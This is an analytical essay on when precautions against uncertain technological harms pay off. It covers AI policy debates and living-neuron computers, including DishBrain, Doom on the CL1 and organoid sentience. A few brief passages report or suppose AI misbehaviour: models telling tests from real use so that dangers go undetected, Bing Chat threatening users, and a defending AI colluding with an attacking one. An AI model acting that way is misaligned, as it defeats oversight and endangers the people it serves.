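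For example, suppose p is 1%, H is $10 billion, e₁ is 0.5 and e₂ is 0.2. The left side is 0.01 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $30 million, so a precaution is worth taking now if it costs less than about $30 million.

Comparing early action with waiting is a stricter test than comparing it with never acting. If the precaution costs $40 million, acting now has an average total cost of $90 million, including the remaining harm. That is less than the $100 million average for never acting, but more than the roughly $80 million average for waiting. Waiting costs less because in 99 cases out of 100 nobody has to buy the precaution.

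LeCun's turbojet argument implies that e₁ is smaller than e₂, because engineers can make a machine much safer once they have its design. If he is right, the left side is negative and acting now isn't justified, however few resources it takes. However, his argument applies to work on future machines. For a model that already exists, e₁ is usually larger than e₂, since a safeguard can't prevent an attack that has already happened.

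The calculation also assumes that people will learn whether the hazard is real before the harm occurs. If they would find out only when it occurred, waiting would mean never acting in time, and the precaution is worth taking if C is less than p × e₁ × H, which is $50 million. Waiting for more evidence therefore makes sense only when there is reason to expect that evidence before the harm.

### Huge harms and unknown odds

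The most worth spending on a precaution rises in proportion to the harm, H. If the harm were $10 trillion, about the scale of a very severe pandemic, a $30 billion precaution would be justified at a probability of 1%, and a $30 million precaution at one in 100,000. This is why people who think AI could kill millions support expensive precautions even when they consider the danger unlikely.

The arithmetic is also easiest to abuse here. Nobody can tell by intuition whether a new kind of disaster has one chance in 10,000 or one in ten million, yet the first figure justifies spending a thousand times as much as the second. If H has no limit, any probability above zero justifies any cost. As Sunstein would insist, the same reasoning applies to the precaution's side effects. A one in 100,000 chance that a ban leads to another $10 trillion disaster adds $100 million to the ban's cost.

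When people can't estimate p, they can calculate how high it would have to be for each precaution to be worth its cost. The figures below use the same H of $10 billion, and the costs are only illustrative.

| Precaution | Cost | Assumed effect | Lowest p at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $1 million | Reveals the hazard in time for a $30 million safeguard to prevent 20% of the harm | 0.05% |
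| Safeguard now | $30 million | Prevents 50% of the harm now, or 20% later | 1% |
| Ban | $1 billion | Prevents all of the harm now, or none later | 10% |

If experts' estimates of the probability of harm range from 0.1% to 5%, monitoring is worth its cost at every estimate. The ban is not worth its cost at any of them, even on the table's generous assumption that it works perfectly. Whether the safeguard is worth its cost depends on which expert is right. Monitoring prevents nothing by itself, but without it people might not learn that the hazard is real until too late. If the harm were $10 trillion, however, the ban would be worth its cost at a probability of one in 10,000, so a supporter of a ban has to defend both the size of the harm and a probability at least that high.

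Another approach, which doesn't use probabilities, is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Steel discusses, would do this only under four conditions: nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe, it requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy, so the rule gives little help with hard ones. AI precautions rarely meet all four. Monitoring requires giving up little but can't guarantee safety, while a worldwide halt might come closer to a guarantee but would require giving up a great deal. Precautions about sentience are harder still to assess because nobody knows how to quantify H.

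### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. Cities later grew up around cars, which made the worse effects of cars much harder to undo.

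In the terms used above, e₂ shrinks as people come to depend on the technology, but p is hardest to estimate when a precaution would work best. Collingridge concluded that people should prefer decisions they can correct later. This advice can favour either restraint or going ahead. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, so it makes sense to be more careful about letting people download a model than about offering it online.

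The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This dilemma is worse than Collingridge's in that some of the evidence may be misleading. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected however long governments wait.

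In 2025, several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to novices, which suggests that the safeguards may have been unnecessary for this group. Adding them was still reasonable, because most people could keep using the models and the companies could relax the safeguards later.

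### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence. A few days earlier, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) had argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, because a major law could do more harm than good if its drafters didn't understand the risk.

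They asked researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also wanted an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of misuse.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent people from gathering that evidence. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, and no law required one.

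Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, serious incident reports and whistleblower protection.

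Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They note that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement had business ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't refute it. The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it looks. When a doctor told Congress in 1965 that it needed more evidence, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

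Still, the distinction between the two kinds of rule is sound. Process rules usually cost less than bans, and they make it more likely that people will learn whether a danger is real before it causes harm. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That is fair for registering a model, but meeting fifteen separate duties in many countries could be a burden, especially for a small company.

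The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. In July 2025, Bommasani and many of the same colleagues asked governments to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. After his veto, Newsom had also commissioned advice from a group of academics. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) counts prediction as evidence, along with harm already observed, and warns that early choices can have lasting effects on how a technology develops. Counting prediction seems right, since evidence of past harm alone would never justify preventing the first case of a new kind of harm.

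### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and that societies will have time to adapt. They reject calculations like the one above for AI catastrophes because forecasters have neither past cases, as insurers have for car accidents, nor a precise model, like the rules that let a poker player calculate the odds. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

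Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to cope with developments that nobody predicted. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can build or obtain powerful models, because it concentrates AI in a few companies and creates single points of failure. They also think a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They illustrate a better defence with phishing, in which criminals use deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model can't detect whether the email it is writing is fraudulent, but mail filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

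The case for acting early is strong for resilience measures, because many of them would be useful even if AI turned out not to be dangerous. Suppose a hospital system spends $30 million on better security and saves $25 million by preventing ordinary cybercrime. The net cost is $5 million, so with the same figures as before, acting now is worthwhile if p is above about 0.17%, rather than 1%. If the savings covered the whole cost, acting now would be justified without an estimate of p.

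Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it may turn out to be zero once people know more. They put AI catastrophe in this category but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to surpass people within about a decade, disputes the category in its reply to their essay, arguing that forecasters have no precise model of nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%.

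Its other main example is COVID-19. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread and expected a global pandemic. Others thought this prediction relied on too many unproven assumptions, and they were wrong. The group acknowledges that some scares come to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, so one success doesn't show that extrapolation usually works. But it is right on its main point, that being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about probabilities apply equally to confident claims that the risk is close to zero.

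The AI Futures Project also doubts that resilience would work against systems much more capable than people. If the AI defending a network has goals its makers didn't intend, it might cooperate with the attacking AI. This objection is serious for such systems but much weaker for those below human level, which mostly do harm through channels that people can defend.

Resilience against weaker systems can fail simply because people don't do their part. The Slammer worm, for example, spread through machines whose owners had not installed an available fix. When a defence depends on many people, a temporary limit on who can use a dangerous model may be needed to give them time to act. In practice, the two camps support many of the same measures, including transparency rules and incident reports, and the AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies".

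### What false alarms cost

When people take precautions against hazards that each have a 1% chance of being real, about 99 in 100 of those hazards will turn out not to be real, even if every decision to act was sound. The consequences of acting on false alarms therefore matter a great deal, and they go beyond the expense of the precautions.

The most direct loss from a precaution is whatever it prevented people from doing. Etzioni's point about medical errors and car accidents applies here. If a restriction delays a system that would have saved lives, those deaths are part of C. They are easy to leave out because nobody can name the people who would have lived.

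A precaution can also do harm. In 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of a flu virus that seemed to resemble the one of 1918, and the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine within about ten weeks. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can lead to paralysis, in roughly one of every 100,000 people who received it. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Officials could have made the vaccine, stored it, and waited to see whether the virus spread.

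False alarms can also make people less willing to believe the next warning. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, partly for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but sceptics have since cited it as proof that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products. If each false alarm costs $10 million in lost trust, the precaution in the earlier example is justified only up to a cost of about $20 million, instead of about $30 million. Monitoring has an advantage here too, because a company can watch for a danger without announcing that it has arrived.

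Critics of early concern also often say it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. The AI Futures Project replies that major AI conferences feature at least ten times as much research on problems such as bias as on catastrophic misalignment. It also estimates that Microsoft alone has more researchers working on bias, privacy and fairness than all companies worldwide have on catastrophic risk. The company comparison is rough because it relies on a projection from 2022, and neither figure measures political or press attention.

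In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about AI as a threat to human survival made people more concerned about that threat but no less concerned about present harms. A legislature may behave differently, since time spent on one bill is not available for another. That is a reason to begin with measures that address both kinds of harm, such as a duty to report incidents, which would cover a chatbot that defrauds pensioners as well as one that breaks into a server.

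## What computers made with living neurons can do

How much precaution a system deserves depends on what it can do. Published experiments show that cultured neurons can get better at very simple tasks within minutes, but they tend to lose the improvement when they rest, and ordinary software handles much of each task. Publicity about living-neuron computers can suggest much greater abilities. In February 2026 the Australian company Cortical Labs posted a video in which human neurons on a chip played the video game Doom, and its website advertises neural systems that need little energy or training data to "master complex tasks".

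### How the devices work

Technicians take a small sample of blood or skin from a human donor, reprogram some of its cells into stem cells, which can multiply indefinitely, and then turn those into neurons. Researchers used to take neurons from animals, usually rodent embryos. *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023) points out that making more devices then meant killing more animals, whereas a few human donors can supply neurons for many devices.

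The neurons can grow as a flat culture, which is a single layer spread across a chip, or as a neural organoid, which is a three-dimensional tissue that reproduces some features of a developing brain. Organoids form when stem cells clump together in a dish they can't stick to. They are smaller than a peppercorn but can contain several million neurons. They are harder to connect to a computer than flat cultures because a flat chip touches only one side of them. Cortical Labs has mostly used flat cultures, while the rival company FinalSpark offers access to small three-dimensional clusters, according to the survey *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026).

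The chip under the cells carries a grid of tiny electrodes. A neuron gives off a small electrical pulse when it fires, and a nearby electrode can detect it. An electrode can also deliver a pulse that makes nearby neurons fire. A computer uses these electrodes to run a task in a repeating cycle:

1. Software encodes the state of the task as pulses. In the video game Pong, for example, the place and rate of the pulses can represent the position of the ball.
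2. The neurons fire in response and pass signals to one another.
3. Software decodes the firing as an action, for instance by moving the paddle up if one region of the culture is more active than another.
4. The game moves on, and software sends the cells the new state, along with feedback on how the action turned out.

This is a closed loop, meaning that the neurons' output changes the signals they receive next.

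Researchers can't reward cultured neurons with food, so they have to use electrical feedback. Cortical Labs bases this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston that nervous systems act to make their surroundings more predictable. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, explains that the cells receive regular pulses after right moves and random pulses after wrong ones. If the theory is correct, the cells will change their activity in ways that avoid the random pulses.

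### DishBrain

The best-known test of this idea is DishBrain, a system that Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues used to train flat cultures of neurons on a simplified version of Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Each culture had roughly 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the cells received four seconds of random pulses and the ball restarted in a random direction.

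The researchers compared the average number of hits before a miss in the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the average in the last fifteen. They ran 239 sessions in which living cultures played the game and 160 control sessions. In some of the controls the chip held nutrient fluid but no cells, in others random noise moved a simulated paddle, and in the rest a living culture moved the paddle without any information about the ball.

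Only the cultures that could sense the ball improved. Human cells began worse than the cell-free controls and ended better than every control. If nothing had changed, gains this large would occur by chance less than once in ten million times. This is convincing evidence of improvement, though not necessarily of a large one. The standard of play was low, since the researchers counted anything over three hits in a row as a "long rally". That probability is also less certain than it looks, because the 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent.

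A second experiment varied the feedback. Cultures that received random pulses after a miss improved during the session. Cultures did not improve significantly if a miss was followed by silence or if the ball simply bounced back into play. The improvement therefore depended on the feedback and not only on time spent receiving pulses. But the cultures did not reliably keep what they had learned from one day to the next.

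A system can improve at Pong without neurons. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* notes that other researchers connected the game to a hydrogel, a water-rich polymer with no cells, and the hydrogel's play also improved. DishBrain is therefore poor evidence that neurons understand anything about the game, though it does provide good evidence that feedback changes how they fire.

The word "sentience" in the paper's title caused more argument than the results. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not involve feeling good or bad. In a 2023 letter to *Neuron*, which had published the study, Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected that the experiments did not support its claims of sentience and intelligence. Dean Burnett, a neuroscientist at Cardiff University, told the BBC that he preferred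 the term "thinking system".

The critics are right about the word "sentient". By the paper's definition, a thermostat that learns when a family is at home would arguably be sentient, but most readers would take the title to claim much more. Kagan now plays the idea down. He told Scientific American that the system was not "even as complex as an insect", and that asking whether the cells like Doom is like asking whether a computer likes its reward function. The DishBrain experiment did not test whether the cells feel anything, so it can't settle that question.

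### Learning from little practice

Supporters of the technology argue that neurons learn from much less practice than AI does. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024) compared DishBrain cultures with three trial-and-error learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. Each algorithm played only 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes. The researchers gave the algorithms the whole screen, the positions of the ball and paddle, or the position of the ball alone, in case too much information slowed their learning.

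The cultures had the highest average number of hits with all three kinds of input, and only they improved significantly on that measure. The algorithms did better on some other measures. A2C significantly increased its share of long rallies with two of the three kinds of input, and with one of those it finished ahead of the human cells.

Seventy rallies is very little practice for an algorithm like DQN, which plays the original Pong better than people do after learning from millions of frames. A computer can simulate those games much faster than anyone could play them, but neurons have to play in real time. The comparison suggests that neurons may be useful where practice is scarce, such as in a robot that would break if it failed thousands of times, but not that they are better than algorithms at Pong.

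Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute ran a much larger study, *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), in which cultures looked for food on a six-by-six grid. A signal indicated where the smell of food was strongest, with one value for ahead, one for left, and one for right or behind. The culture could then go forward, turn left or turn right. The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of settings, such as the strength and frequency of the pulses, on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours. Twelve combinations produced consistent learning. With these, the cultures scored 18% higher than DQN in one version of the task and 25% higher in another, after the same number of moves.

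This is probably the clearest evidence so far that the cells themselves learn. The software that encoded the signals and decoded the firing stayed fixed during each trial, so it could not have caused the improvement. There was almost no learning on chips without neurons or in a control that scrambled which region of the culture controlled which action. The researchers saw learning again when they tried the chosen settings on other cultures, which makes it less likely that the result came from luck in picking the best of 1,296 combinations.

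The task is trivial, though. A program could do it with one rule, which is to go forward if the smell is ahead and otherwise turn towards it. Zhou and colleagues reasonably left such rules out because they wanted to compare systems that learn, but a comparison with the rule would better show how capable the device is.

### Balancing a pole

In a 2026 *Cell Reports* paper, Robbins and colleagues gave mouse organoids the harder task of keeping a virtual pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Software stimulated two neurons at rates that represented the pole's angle and converted the firing of two others into a push. An attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees.

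The organoid received no feedback while balancing the pole. After an attempt, if its last five attempts had gone worse on average than its last twenty, the software could send a training signal, a short burst of pulses to other neurons in the organoid. An algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate based on which choices had preceded better performance. In separate comparisons, the researchers chose the neurons at random or sent no training signal.

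The experiment used 16 organoids, typically in 15-minute cycles with 45 minutes of rest between cycles. A cycle counted as successful if the organoid's better attempts lasted more than 20.5 seconds, a level that the best random controller reached only 1% of the time.

| Training signal | Cycles | Successful cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Chosen by the algorithm, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
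| Chosen by the algorithm in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* reports a rise from 4.5% with random training to 46% with the algorithm's training. These figures come from separate experiments, not from the same organoids before and after training. The comparison between 4.4% and 22.8% is fairer because the researchers alternated those conditions within experiments, and that fivefold difference is still impressive.

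The algorithm trained the organoid but never pushed the cart, so the tissue itself controlled the pole. But people chose which neurons would serve as inputs and outputs, and they chose others if the organoid never balanced the pole for ten seconds in the first cycle. Performance also fell back to its starting level after 45 minutes of rest. David Haussler, one of the researchers, thinks lasting improvement will probably require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use to learn.

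### What the neurons did in Doom

The Doom demonstration used the CL1, a device that Cortical Labs sells. It contains a flat culture, an electrode chip and a life-support system. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, connected it to the game during a hackathon that the company held with Stanford University.

Most of the system was ordinary software. One program turned the screen image and the distances to nearby objects into patterns of pulses. In an example from PC Gamer's *A petri dish of human neurons has learned to play Doom*, a demon on the left of the screen led to pulses on the left side of the culture. The CL1 delivered the pulses to about 200,000 neurons and counted how often they fired. A decoder on another computer translated the counts into moves and shots. PPO, one of the algorithms in the Pong comparison, trained the software according to how well the game went.

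The system therefore contained two things that could learn, the neurons and the software. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a warning in Cole's documentation that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head". The decoder is only supposed to translate the neurons' firing, but if it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, it determines how the game is played.

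An ablation test removes part of a system to find out what it contributes. Cole's code includes options that replace the neurons' firing counts with random numbers or zeros. If the character plays equally well without the real counts, the neurons are contributing nothing. If it plays worse, the decoder depends on the signal, but the neurons may only be passing along information about the screen while the decoder does all the learning. To rule that out, researchers would also have to stop the software from learning and see whether the play still improved, as Zhou and colleagues did with their much simpler task.

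*We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) tested Cole's options without any living cells. In the main set of 451 runs, the character passed a low score threshold 27% of the time with the normal signal, 7% with random numbers and 8% with zeros. It never killed an enemy. Buntz correctly concludes that the decoder does not ignore its input. But software also generated the normal signal in these runs, so the higher scores came from a system with no neurons. A rising score in the full system would therefore not show that its neurons had learned.

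According to Scientific American, the neurons and the algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone. This suggests that the cells contributed something, but they could have transformed the signals in a useful way without learning. Only ablation tests on a living culture could show whether they learned. The cells did not play well. They died often in the game, and Kagan compared them to a beginner who has never seen a computer.

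### Size, lifespan and reliability

Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues at Dresden University of Technology independently tested a CL1 over the internet for *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026). They shrank images of handwritten zeros and ones to 16 pixels each and had a culture distinguish between them. In the best session, the system was right 95.6% of the time. With four kinds of symbol, accuracy fell to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

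Even the 95.6% accuracy is weak evidence of learning. Before giving the culture any feedback, the researchers had trained a decoder to recognise its responses, and the system was already right 91.9% of the time. Feedback can account for at most 3.7 percentage points, and that was in the best of 55 sessions with the most successful type of encoding. With other types, accuracy fell once feedback began.

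The electrodes seriously limit how much information can pass between the software and the neurons. A CL1 culture has around 800,000 neurons and 60 usable electrodes, or more than 13,000 neurons per electrode, so the software can send and receive only a crude summary of what the culture might be able to process. The chips used with the mouse organoids could record from up to 1,024 places but stimulate at most 32 at a time.

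Cultures also differ from one another and change over time. Schottlender and colleagues found that the signals at some electrodes drifted, and in later experiments the activity became concentrated in one small part of the chip, which reduced accuracy. They used only one culture, so their figures may not hold for others. Because cultures differ, Zhou and colleagues had to average scores across several of them.

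The neurons in a CL1 live for up to six months. When a culture dies, anything it has learned is lost. Replacing the neurons is slow because human neurons can take almost three months to mature.

### From the laboratory to the data centre

Cortical Labs has sold the CL1 since 2025. Punto Informatico's *Data center usa neuroni umani per l'AI* says that it costs $35,000 to buy or $300 a week to rent, and that the company requires customers to obtain ethical approval before using it. Customers can also run experiments remotely, as the Dresden group did. The company's investors include In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA set up.

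In August 2026 the company, the National University of Singapore and the data-centre operator DayOne switched on a rack of 20 units in Singapore (Stan, 2026, *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*). TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* describes plans to expand to as many as 1,000 units there and to install 120 in Melbourne. The Melbourne centre is already running, according to RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»*. Technicians in Singapore have to feed the cells every three days.

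IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) puts the rack's total at 16 million human neurons. RTVI notes that news outlets disagree about the number per unit, with some giving 800,000 and others at least 200,000, so the total could be as low as 4 million. Neither total is much of a guide to the rack's abilities, because no synapses connect its twenty cultures into a single large brain. Even the higher figure per unit is below a honeybee's million neurons.

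For now the partners mainly want to study neurological diseases and test drugs. Living neurons are useful for this even if they compute badly, since a drug's effect on them may resemble its effect on a patient. The partners also mention humanoid robots and fraud detection as possible later uses. Haussler says his own group does not want to replace computers with brain tissue. He thinks doing so would raise serious ethical problems, especially with human organoids.

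The case for using neurons as computers rests largely on energy. Cortical Labs says that each CL1 draws about 25 watts. Punto Informatico's figure of 850 to 1,000 watts per unit is so much higher that it may really describe a whole rack. But power alone doesn't show efficiency, which depends on how much work the device does. In the Dresden experiment, a session of 1,000 images took about three hours. At 25 watts, that comes to

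25 watts × 10,800 seconds ÷ 1,000 images = 270 joules per image

A chip that drew five watts and sorted 1,000 images a second would use 0.005 joules per image, about 50,000 times less than the Dresden experiment. The Dresden researchers were not trying to save energy, and feedback took up much of the session. Still, a culture of brain cells is not automatically as efficient as a brain.

### What silicon AI can do that these systems cannot

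The scientists who work with the Singapore rack acknowledge that it is weaker than conventional processors, according to Newsbomb's *Σιγκαπούρη*. Current AI models can write software, hold conversations and help prove famous theorems, while no living-neuron computer can use language or follow a written instruction. The Dresden system struggled with four kinds of symbol, whereas a small program on a laptop can recognise all ten handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy.

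Silicon AI also keeps what it learns. A company can store a trained model for years and run thousands of identical copies. Nobody can copy a trained culture, because what it has learned depends on connections among its cells that no instrument can fully read out or reproduce. A living-neuron computer therefore could not spread from machine to machine as a computer worm does. It also could not design a poison or find a flaw in a hospital's software. Someone could connect one to dangerous equipment, but ordinary software is cheaper and more reliable.

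Kagan argues that brains still have abilities that AI lacks, such as finding a way to make a cup of tea in someone else's house. That is a fair point about people, who have whole brains, bodies and years of experience, but a flat culture of neurons with 60 electrodes lacks this ability too.

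## The case for and against precautions on living-neuron computers

Most arguments for restricting living-neuron computers concern harm to the tissue itself, because a device that struggles to tell four symbols apart is unlikely to hurt anyone. Some philosophers and ethicists want precautions in case the tissue can suffer, though they disagree about what the warning sign would be. A much weaker argument is that living neurons might help produce an AI that people can't control.

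### What might indicate that tissue can suffer

Researchers usually judge whether an animal feels pain by its behavior. If an injured animal learns to give itself a painkiller, for example, it is probably in pain. Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, point out that this approach fails for organoids, which have little or no means of sensing the world or acting on it. They propose looking at anatomy instead.

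Scientists disagree about which parts of the human brain produce conscious experience. Some favour a particular area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, while others favour activity across much of the cortex or its connections with the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The neuroscientist Björn Merker thinks the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, may be enough by itself. Birch and Browning would regulate research on any organoid with a structure or mechanism that is sufficient for consciousness according to at least one serious and credible theory. In practice, their warning signs are a discernible midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate (a layer beneath the cortex in a developing fetus).

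Birch and Browning deliberately require little evidence before taking precautions. They accept that the evidence for Merker's theory is fairly weak, but they think nobody can rule it out. They propose a moderate response, which is to bring such organoids under the British law on animal experiments. That law requires an ethical review, a weighing of harms against benefits, and proof that the scientists have considered gentler methods or alternatives. Scientists could still use the tissue, but not where a simpler model would do. Some people object that this could delay medical advances. Birch and Browning reply that the same objection applies to rules on animal experiments, where most people find it unpersuasive.

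They also reject an easier test from the ethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu, who proposed no extra rules until an organoid resembled the brain of a 20-week-old fetus. Nobody knows when a fetus becomes sentient, and other researchers have suggested 12 weeks as the cautious limit, so fetal age is a highly uncertain measure and a poor guide to organoids.

Birch and Browning thought that no organoid had yet reached their threshold, but that is less clear now. In 2025 researchers joined four organoids, including one that modelled the thalamus and one that modelled the cortex, to study how signals about touch and pain reach the brain. It is debatable whether a cluster of thalamus-like cells counts as a discernible thalamus. The joined organoids were a laboratory model of the nervous system, not a computer. The CL1, the device on sale, contains a flat layer of neurons with no distinct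 brain regions, so it is no cause for alarm by this standard.

*Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) focuses more on what the tissue does. It starts from the free energy principle, the theory behind DishBrain's feedback. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms has extended this principle into a theory of feeling, in which rising uncertainty is unpleasant and falling uncertainty is pleasant. If Solms is right, the random pulses after each miss in Pong might be unpleasant to a sufficiently complex culture. The warning sign would then be a complex closed loop in which the tissue learns by reducing its prediction errors.

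Milford and colleagues compare DishBrain with four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers necessary for suffering:

1. The system has conscious experiences.
2. It has a model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
3. It has preferences, and it feels bad when something thwarts them.
4. It cannot distance itself from the bad feeling, which seems undeniably real to it.

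They find no clear evidence that DishBrain suffers, but nothing in its makers' theory that rules it out. They would strictly limit the number and type of neurons in such experiments, what researchers use them for and how long they last, at least until scientists have some agreement about what consciousness is and how to measure it. They think a moratorium on all related research may go too far.

This argument is awkward for Cortical Labs because it starts from the company's own theory. But the company can accept the free energy principle as an account of learning and reject Solms's account of feeling. Solms also ties feeling to homeostasis, the process that keeps an organism's temperature, energy supply and other conditions within safe limits. Technicians fed DishBrain's cells however badly they played Pong, so missing the ball did not threaten the cells' survival and was very different from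 hunger or pain.

The two warning signs can also give different results. A large flat culture that learned a complicated game might worry Milford and colleagues while lacking every structure on Birch and Browning's list. An organoid with a working midbrain but no connection to anything would meet Birch and Browning's threshold, though it would have no game to play and no errors to reduce. A regulator who used only one sign could therefore miss tissue that suffers.

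A direct measurement would be better than either sign. Doctors can estimate whether an unresponsive patient is conscious by sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and measuring how complex the electrical response is. Milford and colleagues doubt that DishBrain has enough neurons to produce a high score. Any score would also be hard to interpret, since human infants score differently from adults on such measures.

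### The comparison with a bee

In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met at Asilomar to discuss the oversight of organoids. Biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering at the same Californian conference centre 50 years earlier. Stanford's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the meeting's report, says that organoids can now contain one to two million neurons. A bee's brain has a comparable number, and scientists increasingly regard honeybees as potentially sentient.

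The comparison with bees is a good answer to the objection that organoids are too small to worry about. Milford and colleagues themselves doubt that DishBrain is conscious, partly because it has about a million neurons and a person has nearly a hundred billion. But if a bee can feel pain with a million neurons, having so few doesn't rule out sentience.

But the evidence that bees may be sentient comes mostly from how they behave, not how many neurons they have. Experiments in 2022 found that bumblebees avoid an uncomfortably hot feeder unless it offers sweeter syrup, which suggests that they weigh discomfort against reward. They also roll small balls around without any reward. A bee does these things with eyes, antennae, and a brain whose parts evolved to work together. An organoid can have as many neurons as a bee without being organised in this way. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor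 who helped lead the Asilomar meeting, says in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) that organoids "don't have the right architecture". The article compares them to a broom closet or a stairwell rather than a whole skyscraper.

Protecting organoids before insects may also be inconsistent. The British law that Birch and Browning want to extend protects vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, but not insects. Under their proposal, an organoid with a discernible midbrain would get protection that a bee doesn't have, although there is far better evidence that the bee can suffer. Bees may deserve more protection, but anyone who uses them to argue for precautions on tissue has to explain why the tissue should come first.

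### Reasons for doubt

Participants at Asilomar thought current organoids are unlikely to be sentient. According to Stanford's report, organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that scientists think are essential for consciousness in mammals. Unless transplanted into an animal, they also have no sense organs, no muscles and no body to regulate.

Some of these reasons are weaker for living-neuron computers than for organoids in a dish, because a closed loop provides a crude substitute for senses and muscles. The point about the thalamus is also weaker if bees are sentient, since bees have neither a thalamus nor a cortex, though human cortical neurons might still need those connections. The lack of a body is the best reason for doubt, because pain and hunger help an animal keep its body alive, and a culture on a chip can do nothing to keep itself alive.

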